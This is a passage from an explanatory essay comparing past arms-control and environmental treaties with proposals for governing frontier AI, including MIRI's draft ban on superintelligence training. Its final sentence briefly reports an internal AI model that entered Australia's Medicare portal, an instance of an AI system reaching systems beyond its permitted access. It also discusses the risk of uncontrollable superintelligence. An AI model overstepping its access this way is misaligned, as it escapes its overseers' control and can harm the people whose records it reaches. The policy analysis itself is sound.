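Historians disagree about whether either government was sincere. Shane Maddock has suggested that Baruch's plan was an obvious propaganda ploy, and David Painter and Melvyn Leffler have questioned whether it was a genuine attempt at cooperation. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the programme.

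Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed targets for American bombs. The American military wanted atomic weapons to offset the large Soviet army in Europe. American officials also felt little urgency, because they expected to stay ahead for years. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following year.

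Zaidi and Dafoe think international control could have succeeded only in very different circumstances, for example if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong or Stalin had died in 1945. They are probably right about the Baruch Plan, but the evidence that no plan could have worked is weaker. The American government never offered to stop making bombs as a first step, so nobody knows how Stalin would have replied. Historians also know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

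The American monopoly is also a real example of the commitment problem, since the United States had a lead it was bound to lose. Several American generals favoured a preventive war, but the United States did not start one. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons: the public was tired of war, the Soviet army would probably have overrun Europe, and American officials thought they had more time than they did. They add that reliable news of Soviet progress might have made an attack more likely, which agrees with the race models in which knowing a rival's strength can increase the danger.

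### Inspectors and a bargain

The first lasting nuclear institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was much more modest. President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 that countries share peaceful nuclear technology under international supervision, and the agency began work in Vienna in 1957. It helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they are not diverting material to weapons, but it owns no uranium mines or power stations. A post on the forum LessWrong, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, correctly calls it "much weaker" than the authority Baruch wanted, but governments would probably not have accepted a stronger one.

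The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 expanded the role of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors. It recognised five nuclear powers, the same five that hold vetoes in the Security Council. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they would have access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many members complain that the five have not kept their side of the agreement.

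A non-nuclear state with a hostile neighbour had the most to gain by cheating. Inspectors tried to detect cheating by auditing uranium and plutonium, using seals and cameras to show whether anyone had moved the material. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet-bloc inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of an economy, so an inspector learns little about anything else. West Germany also benefited from inspections because they let it show the Soviet Union that it was not building a bomb.

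President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear states; India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty; and North Korea, which joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. North Korea is under heavy sanctions and still has its weapons. Iraq ran a secret programme while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and its full extent became known only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then asked for wider powers to look for undeclared activity, and many members have granted them. In June 2025, after the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The punishment for cheating has ranged from sanctions to war, depending on what powerful states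 were willing to do.

The two superpowers were on the same side in this treaty, unlike in Baruch's plan. Neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and neither had to give up its own. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for two leading AI powers that want to keep dangerous systems from third parties than for two that want to restrain each other.

The United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their nuclear arsenals in 1972, when each could already destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. More warheads would have made neither side much safer, so both gave up little by accepting limits. A 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases, but the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000.

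The last of these treaties, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year, but the two governments never formally agreed to do so. Even agreements that had worked for decades lapsed after the political relationship that made them possible broke down.

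### A ban without inspectors

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without asking for anything in return. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and biological weapons might have given poorer countries a cheap way to threaten it. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but allows them to study dangerous germs for medical and protective purposes.

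The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Inspection would be difficult anyway, because the equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a small laboratory can hold enough of a pathogen to start a large production run. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and used Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug developer, as cover. Some of those who worked on it later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected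 a leak from the laboratory, while some eminent American scientists found the meat explanation plausible, but neither group could visit the site to check.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, revealed the secret programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. The Soviet Union was never punished for it. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's laboratories, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia has never let foreign inspectors into its main military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the whole convention, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

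The Biological Weapons Convention has some value, because most countries seem to have complied with it and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons. But the Soviet case shows that a large state can hide a forbidden programme inside a legitimate industry for many years, even while its main rival is watching.

### A ban with inspectors

Negotiators learned from this when they wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Members had to declare and destroy their stocks, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects military sites and ordinary chemical plants. The chemical industry helped design the inspections, partly to protect its trade secrets. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, though none ever has.

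By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. Much of this belonged to the United States and Russia. Chemical weapons had become less useful to both countries because they had better ways to kill soldiers and their own troops had masks and protective suits. An army also needs tonnes of these chemicals to affect a battle, so a small hidden stock would not decide a war between the two.

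A government fighting a rebellion had more to gain than others from keeping chemical weapons. Syria stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013. That August, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in rebel-held areas outside Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb the government's forces. Russia, Syria's ally, arranged for Syria to join the convention instead. Within a year, while the civil war continued, Syria had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

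But Syria had not declared its entire chemical weapons program. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and the United States responded by firing missiles at a Syrian air base. A joint inquiry by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, but Russia vetoed the inquiry's renewal. After another chemical attack in 2018, the United States struck Syria again, this time with Britain and France. In 2021 the members of the OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights. None of these measures made the government give up what it had hidden. Inspectors got a real opportunity to find the rest only when rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government offered to help.

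The inspectors were much better at establishing what had happened in Syria than at stopping it. The threat of force in 2013 led Syria to give up most of its chemicals, but its ally Russia later protected it from the Security Council.

### Saving the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs within about a decade. Later amendments required an almost complete phase-out.

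A country that stayed out could have gone on making cheap CFCs while others paid to protect it from skin cancer. The protocol dealt with this by barring members from buying CFCs from non-members and, after a few years, from selling to them, so a country outside would have lost most of its market. In Barrett's model, treaties need this kind of penalty. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund paid for their new equipment.

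Companies also influenced how CFCs were controlled. DuPont, the largest producer, at first resisted strict controls. But it was developing substitutes, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its customers could keep their refrigerators, and the substitutes cost little more for most uses.

Countries report their own production, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and other scientists soon traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities closed illegal factories, and emissions quickly fell. A few years of cheating had only a small effect on the ozone layer. In the 1990s, Russia admitted that it could not meet its deadline, and other governments paid to close its factories.

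Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica some decades later.

### How AI compares

AI shares some features with each of these technologies:

| Technology | Physical inputs | Main developers | Civilian value | Speed of change | Does a small violation matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
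| Nuclear weapons | Uranium and large plants, fairly easy to find | States | Moderate, mainly electricity | Slow after the 1950s | Yes, though one bomb would not win a war between great powers |
| Biological weapons | Germs and ordinary laboratory equipment | States, using methods that drug companies share | Very high for the underlying science | Fast | Yes, if the germ is contagious |
| Chemical weapons | Tonnes of chemicals | States, with a large private industry alongside | Very high for the underlying industry | Slow | In a war between armies, not much |
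| CFCs | Factories, and gas that scientists can measure in the air | A few large companies | High, but replaceable | Slow | Hardly at all |
| Frontier AI | Chips and data centres for training; a finished model is a file | Private companies | Very high | Very fast | Unknown, possibly a great deal |

Training a frontier AI model leaves a physical trace somewhat like that of a nuclear programme. Copying the finished model leaves almost none, so in this respect it is more like a germ than a bomb. Controls based on those for uranium could therefore work until a model leaks or its developer publishes it, and then fail.

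Dangerous technologies can be controlled even when private companies own them. Companies helped the chemical weapons and ozone agreements work, but they did not have to give up their main business. DuPont could sell a different chemical, and the chemical industry had little use for nerve gas. A limit on frontier AI, however, would restrict the product that the leading AI companies most want to sell. No substitute does the same things without the danger, although narrower systems might be good enough for some customers.

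Negotiators could agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention despite the chemical industry's high civilian value because they could separate the weapons from the industry. Separating military from civilian uses is harder with AI, for example with systems that search for security holes in software. Inspectors checking AI would also see much more than IAEA inspectors do, because AI is spreading through armies and businesses instead of staying in a few isolated plants.

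The Montreal Protocol has a voting procedure that could be useful for controlling a technology that changes quickly. A two-thirds vote of its members can tighten limits on substances the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind even members who voted against them. This is a rare exception to the rule that states must consent to each new obligation. States accepted it for refrigerants, but they might not accept it for a technology they think their military security depends on.

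### The nuclear analogy

Writers on AI turn to the nuclear case more than any other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it for AI. The comparison appeals largely because both technologies combine great danger, great usefulness and rivalry between great powers. The nuclear case also shows that governments will consider radical ideas in a crisis. In 1946, US officials seriously discussed giving up their country's monopoly on nuclear weapons, which would have sounded absurd a few years earlier.

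Comparing AI to nuclear weapons invites many objections. AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies lead its development, and software is harder to monitor than uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the nuclear case, list most of these objections. They also note that everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas governments may have to control a future technology before it has done harm on that scale.

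The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is in their strategic value. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, further nuclear weapons are worth much less to it, whereas better AI systems have no obvious point at which they stop being worth having. The arms control of the 1970s depended on the two superpowers reaching the point where more weapons added little, and RAND's Benjamin Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did too. If AI has no such point, rivals may never reach the stage at which limits became acceptable to the superpowers. And if the greatest danger comes when somebody first builds a superintelligence, it would be too late to agree on limits once both sides have one.

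Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful despite the differences. Nuclear history can provide concepts such as deterrence, widen the range of policies people consider, and show them what to avoid. The differences can also be informative, for example if inspection worked for uranium but would not work for software.

This defends the study of nuclear history better than it defends particular lessons. Warnings, like recommendations, depend on a relevant similarity between the two cases. The Baruch Plan's failure is relevant to AI only if the causes of that failure, such as one side's monopoly and the fear that inspectors would identify targets, are present again. Hatz also included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, which excluded anyone who had examined the analogy and found nothing to recommend.

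The analogy can mislead its supporters too. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites the agreements of the 1970s as grounds for hope and says that giving up sovereignty over arms is "largely symbolic". But Baruch's plan would have required more than a symbolic sacrifice from Stalin. It would have put foreign managers in charge of Soviet nuclear plants and revealed to the United States where the country's uranium was.

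### What four cases can show

The Montreal Protocol shows that countries can give up a profitable technology without a world government, and the Soviet germ weapons programme shows that signing a treaty doesn't guarantee compliance. Each case is enough to disprove a general claim to the contrary, but neither shows how likely an AI agreement is to succeed.

It is also hard to tell which feature of a case explains its outcome. The ozone agreement had trade penalties, cheap substitutes, money for poor countries and room for small violations. With only four cases and at least as many possible causes, several explanations fit equally well. These cases are also famous, and others might have given a different impression. Between the world wars, for example, governments limited the size of their battleships by treaty for over a decade, until Japan withdrew and the limits collapsed.

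Zaidi and Dafoe recognise that the Baruch Plan is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They advise readers to focus less on the outcome than on how the people involved formed their beliefs and made decisions. This is sensible, and it makes the evidence richer. We know from the documents that American officials overestimated their lead and that Baruch's pride affected the plan. Both could easily happen again, but we can't tell from one case how often to expect them.

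The cases also cannot show what states would have done without a treaty. The superpowers might have destroyed most of their chemical weapons anyway, since they had little use for them. The 25 nuclear powers Kennedy warned of might not have emerged even without a treaty, because bombs were expensive and allies offered protection. To measure a treaty's effect, researchers need to study many more agreements and compare the states that joined with similar states that did not.

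## Statistical studies of whether treaties work

States keep most of their treaties, although hardly anybody punishes those that break one. In the early 1990s a group of scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that punishment matters little. In their view, governments usually break a treaty because its wording is unclear, because they lack the means to carry it out, or because circumstances have changed. If they are right, better procedures for settling disputes, technical help and more openness would be enough to secure compliance, and the lack of a global enforcer would matter much less than game theorists think.

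### Why good compliance proves little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that governments generally comply with treaties but reject the conclusion drawn from this. They imagine a school district that has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. A school board member counts the wrong notes at its concerts, finds no more than in a neighbouring district, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose which commitments to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

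A hypothetical example shows how misleading the compliance rate can be. Suppose that, of 100 states, 80 have little interest in a certain weapon and 20 find it tempting. Without a treaty, 5% of the uninterested states and half of the tempted ones would start a weapons programme within ten years.

Suppose that only the 80 uninterested states join a treaty, and that it has no effect on anyone. Four members break it by starting programmes, and ten of the 20 tempted states outside it start programmes too. A researcher who compared members with outsiders would conclude that the treaty had cut the chance of a state starting a programme from 50% to 5%. Suppose instead that the treaty also offers its members useful technology, so that ten of the tempted states join, and that inspections reduce these ten states' chance of starting a programme to 20%.

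| | Treaty with no effect | Treaty that works |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 80 | 90 |
| Members that start a programme | 4 | 6 |
| Compliance rate | 95% | 93% |
| Programmes in all 100 states | 14 | 11 |

The treaty that works has the worse record, because it attracted states that found it hard to keep.

### Deep and shallow treaties

Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their model of a tariff agreement, two countries would each charge 100% without an agreement. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. A larger cut makes cheating more profitable and so needs a longer punishment, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

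Many well-known treaties look shallow by this standard. SALT II, which the superpowers signed in 1979, let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%, roughly as both sides had already planned. Downs and colleagues also cite economists who thought the Montreal Protocol of 1987 mostly committed countries to cuts in CFCs that they were ready to make anyway. That may be true of the original treaty, but it is less plausible for its much stricter amendments.

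The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty was much more demanding, and its members broke it repeatedly. Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons instead of the permitted 33,000. Vague wording explains some of the violations, but not the oversized cruisers.

The arms agreements at the end of the Cold War fit this theory less well. START, for example, cut the warheads it covered by about 40% but had no provision for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so the treaty may not have changed much. They may be right, but the same kind of argument could explain away almost any deep treaty that states kept.

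Their argument is also about treaties that members have a reason to cheat on. In an assurance game, a treaty could make a large change, such as ending a race, without leaving either state a reason to cheat. Deep treaties therefore need strong enforcement only when the temptation to cheat grows with depth, as it does in the tariff model.

### A review of 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) brought together the statistical research on treaties among more than two countries. Steven Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the work took ten years and that his team went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine in one analysis. It covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, according to an interview with his co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus.

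The treaties on trade and finance had measurable intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did not. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with the most harm, including an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and expect few consequences if they break them.

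Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design feature that seemed to help. Enforcement here means penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's governing body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with success. This does not contradict models in which detection deters states from cheating, because those models assume that somebody will respond to detected violations.

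The team's plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed comparisons of policy areas and enforcement mechanisms, so the team had not simply searched the results for a pattern. But the plan also listed several other comparisons, and with enough comparisons some differences will look important by chance.

A more serious objection is that the review measured how clearly each effect differed from zero, not how large it was. To compare outcomes as different as trade and torture, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its statistical uncertainty. If two studies find the same effect but one has a hundred times as much data, the larger study's Z-statistic will be about ten times as high. Trade economists have records for thousands of pairs of countries, so trade treaties may look more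 effective partly because their effects are easier to detect.

The working paper *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on how the World Trade Organization and its predecessor affected trade. The average effect was positive and statistically significant, but individual estimates varied widely and some were negative.

For the other treaties, studies may have found no effect only because there is too little evidence. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some areas have had too little rigorous study. A treaty that nearly every state has joined is also hard to evaluate, because few outsiders remain for comparison. If the treaty also changes what outsiders do, for instance by persuading companies to develop a safer product for everyone, comparing members with outsiders will miss much of its benefit.

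Governments also choose which treaties carry penalties. They may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more useful than it is. Poirier and Hoffman nevertheless conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. The evidence justifies asking for penalties but is too weak to rule out every treaty that lacks them.

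### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Researchers have studied the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) more closely than most security treaties. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 13 statistical studies. Six linked membership with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

These studies are difficult partly because governments hide their weapons programmes, so researchers disagree about when some of them began and ended. Few countries have built a bomb, so reclassifying one or two can change a result. Countries also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty for different reasons. Some never wanted nuclear weapons. Others did, but joined reluctantly under pressure from allies and then came under inspection. Sometimes one government joins and a later one regrets it. This may have happened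 in Iran, where the Shah's government ratified the treaty in 1970, nine years before the revolution. The treaty restrains only countries that joined reluctantly or later regretted joining, but members in all three groups have good reason to say they never wanted a bomb.

In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for differences between countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and those that didn't. They estimated how likely each country was to join, based on its known characteristics, then compared members with non-members that had been about as likely to join. They estimated that a country had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year outside the treaty and a 1.14% chance inside it.

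Matching adjusts only for differences that researchers can measure, and they cannot measure a government's secret desire for a bomb. If governments with that desire tended not to join, the treaty would seem more effective than it was. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistical studies can ever settle the question.

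Any effect of membership may also come from something other than the treaty's text. Membership brought inspections, access to nuclear technology and the risk of angering a powerful ally, and the estimate does not separate these influences.

### Sanctions that nobody has to impose

In the late 1970s, the US Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that sanctions since then have not stopped nuclear programmes already under way, but that the threat of them has deterred governments from starting new ones.

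A simple count of imposed sanctions would miss the states that the threat of sanctions deterred. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb, the threat deters eight, and the United States sanctions the other two without changing their minds. Both sanctions failed, but the policy stopped eight of the ten programmes. Sanctions therefore look less effective than they are, because only the most determined states face them. Selection has the opposite effect on treaties when the states that join were already willing to comply.

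The threat of sanctions works best on countries that depend on the United States for trade or protection. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller argues that civilian nuclear power can make a country more vulnerable to this threat, since a country with reactors has more to lose from sanctions and attracts more monitoring. He found that such countries were no more likely than others to seek a bomb. Reviewers of his later book, in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum on international security, found his evidence on sanctions convincing. But the main suppliers of nuclear technology also began to coordinate their export controls in the 1970s, which makes it harder to attribute the decline to sanctions alone.

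### Why arms control is rare

These studies cover only existing agreements, but most arms races have never had one. Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Rivals could often save money by agreeing to keep their relative strength the same. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they don't, because a state could open its territory to inspectors.

Their answer is that inspectors see too much. Someone who checks a military base for forbidden missiles also learns where its defences are weak. Inspection therefore has to be thorough enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting state would gain by breaking the agreement and attacking.

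In their model, a state that promises not to arm may still work on a weapon in secret. Each period the work costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it hasn't succeeded, the other side discovers it with probability *q*. Success would be worth *G* to the cheat, while the agreement saves the two sides a total of *S* by avoiding an arms race or war. The most that the other side can offer for compliance is *S*, and a cheat loses this reward if its work either succeeds or comes to light. Leaving out the small discount for future payoffs, an agreement can deter cheating if

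[*λ* + *q*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

With invented values of *λ* = 0.1, *G* = 100, *S* = 20 and *k* = 1, the right side is 9 and the left side is 2 + 18*q*, so the chance of detection must be at least 39% per period. If satellites and spies can provide that, the states need no inspectors. If they cannot, the outcome depends on what inspectors would reveal. If an attack becomes worthwhile for the inspecting state once inspections give a 33% chance of detection, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides.

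Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three historical cases. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, even after giving up its forbidden weapons, because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to confirm that Germany was weak, while Britain feared that inspections would expose its own weakness. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could count from outside, and allowed inspections only where they revealed little.

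Their account of the naval treaties is less convincing. They say limits on large warships succeeded because states could check them reliably through espionage, but Downs and colleagues cite a historian who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Perhaps spies could count battleships but not determine their tonnage. If so, the agreement could work only while the hidden tonnage did not matter much.

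The three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the theory explains something important if it is right about them, but they are case histories and not a statistical test. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that inspection becomes a problem only once both sides are willing to bargain. Vaynman's 2026 book also considers factors other than inspection. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, it argues that a change of leader or unrest at home can make an agreement possible by creating uncertainty about a rival's future.

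*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) extends the theory to technologies with both civilian and military uses. It considers how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how widely the technology has spread through the army and the economy. The worst case for a treaty is a widespread technology whose uses are hard to tell apart. Advanced AI seems to fit that description, though engineers are working on ways to check AI without exposing secrets.

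### From averages to AI

An agreement between the United States and China on frontier AI would resemble few of the treaties in these studies. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no nuclear weapons when they agreed to forgo them. Treaties in which leading powers limited their own best weapons are rare, and many of them involved the United States and the Soviet Union. Miller's findings suggest Washington could deter a state that needs American chips, but they are much weaker evidence about a rival that can make its own.

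Trade agreements, which have the best statistical record, can also tolerate a lot of cheating. A country that raises a tariff illegally does limited damage, and its partners can raise theirs in return. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty can tolerate some failure. If each of its roughly 190 members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing a bomb in a given year, about two would be pursuing one that year, but a bomb usually takes years to build, so others may be able to intervene.

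If one secret project could produce an uncontrollable superintelligence, average compliance would matter much less than the single worst case. Suppose ten states are capable of such a project and each has a 95% chance of keeping its promise. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one cheats is about 40%. With only two such states, it is about 10%. Those two would each have to be about 99.5% reliable to bring it down to 1%, and no study of past treaties can measure reliability that precisely.

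## Proposed international agreements and institutions for AI

Governments have not tried any of the more ambitious arrangements proposed for advanced AI, so the proposals can show what an arrangement would need but not whether states would accept it. They range from a ban on superintelligence to a wait of two or three months between one model and the next. Each has to specify who decides, what to limit, which countries must join and how to respond to countries that cheat.

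### A ban with inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, has studied the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades. Its leaders expect human extinction if anyone builds one using methods like today's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by four of its staff in November 2025, is the most detailed design so far. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until people know how to control a superintelligence, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues argue that readers can support this without sharing MIRI's pessimism, because many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and governments already impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of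 times less likely.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members and could admit other states with power over AI development. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. They hope nearly every other country would join as an ordinary member, either for security and access to AI infrastructure or under pressure from sanctions. In 2025, they estimated that a pause without broad membership would be short: about six months before a Chinese company caught up if only the United States paused, and perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did if China paused too.

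The main limit is on training. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone could train a smaller model freely. The ban starts at a tenth of the European Union's compute threshold, which is less compute than some models that existed in 2025 had used. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones at that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low.

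To enforce this, the coalition would need to know where the chips are. Police and intelligence agencies would search for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informers and surprise inspections. New chips would be tracked from the few factories that make them. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, the leading Nvidia chip of 2023, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips, though devices built into the chips might later do some of the inspectors' work.

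### Why the draft also restricts research

The draft would also forbid research into more powerful general AI. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but see no alternative, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. After five years at that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹. That is below even the monitoring threshold, and 16 unmonitored chips could do the training in three days. A single discovery can also save years of work. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of seven.

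Proponents think the restriction is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and spy on one another. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list, because an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest forbidden work. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

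The restriction has to be very effective to matter. At the usual pace of progress, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today could be trained below the monitoring threshold in a little over four years. If the restriction only halved that pace, this would take a little over eight years, well short of the decades the draft allows for. The council could keep lowering the thresholds, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

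### Enforcement, costs and replies

Violators would face diplomatic pressure, sanctions, visa bans and a cut-off of chip supplies. If these failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, wording broad enough to include sabotage and even military force. The United States and China, the two leading members, could probably take these measures against a third country. But if one of them cheated, only the other would be strong enough to respond, so the agreement between them would still have to be self-enforcing.

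Scher and colleagues concede that under their proposal the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. They also concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous because a controllable superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world.

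That reply works only if somebody can control a superintelligence, while the main argument for the draft is that nobody could. The two arguments are compatible, since together they cover both possibilities. Still, someone who thinks superintelligence is a long way off would be accepting more surveillance now to prevent a tyranny that might never come. A council of two with worldwide powers could also be hard to remove, a danger familiar from the debate over world government.

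Another weakness is that a country could openly abandon the agreement and quickly resume training, because the draft does not eliminate chips. Dismantling the chips and the factories might make this breakout take a decade or more, but the world would lose the AI it already uses. Scher and colleagues chose the milder option and say they are optimistic that good verification, with the political will to act on it, would be enough.

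Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, so they suggest adopting the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. States are more likely to accept easy steps, as Barrett's work on treaties suggests, but easy steps may change little. Delay also has a downside, because more chips spread and more capable models appear every year. The draft controls training and mostly leaves the use of existing models alone. They say this would no longer be enough once a model could do catastrophic harm or automate much of AI research. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic described the second condition as already starting to be met, so a government that adopted the draft now might need the more invasive controls its designers had hoped to avoid.

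### Who is asking for a ban

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for developing it. The MIRI draft describes one form such a prohibition could take.

The Future of Life Institute made more immediate demands while world leaders met at the United Nations in September 2026. *Statement*, by its president (Aguirre, 2026), called on every country to license AI companies both before they develop a system and before they release it, and to make executives criminally liable for significant harm. It also called on countries to halt the most dangerous work, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves its own design and builds its successors. Each country would bar companies that failed basic safety requirements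 from its market.

Using market access as leverage needs no council, unlike the MIRI draft, and a country could begin alone. A country with a large market could put real pressure on a foreign company. But market access gives little control over a system that a company builds and uses only in its own offices, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen. The model that entered Australia's Medicare portal was also internal.

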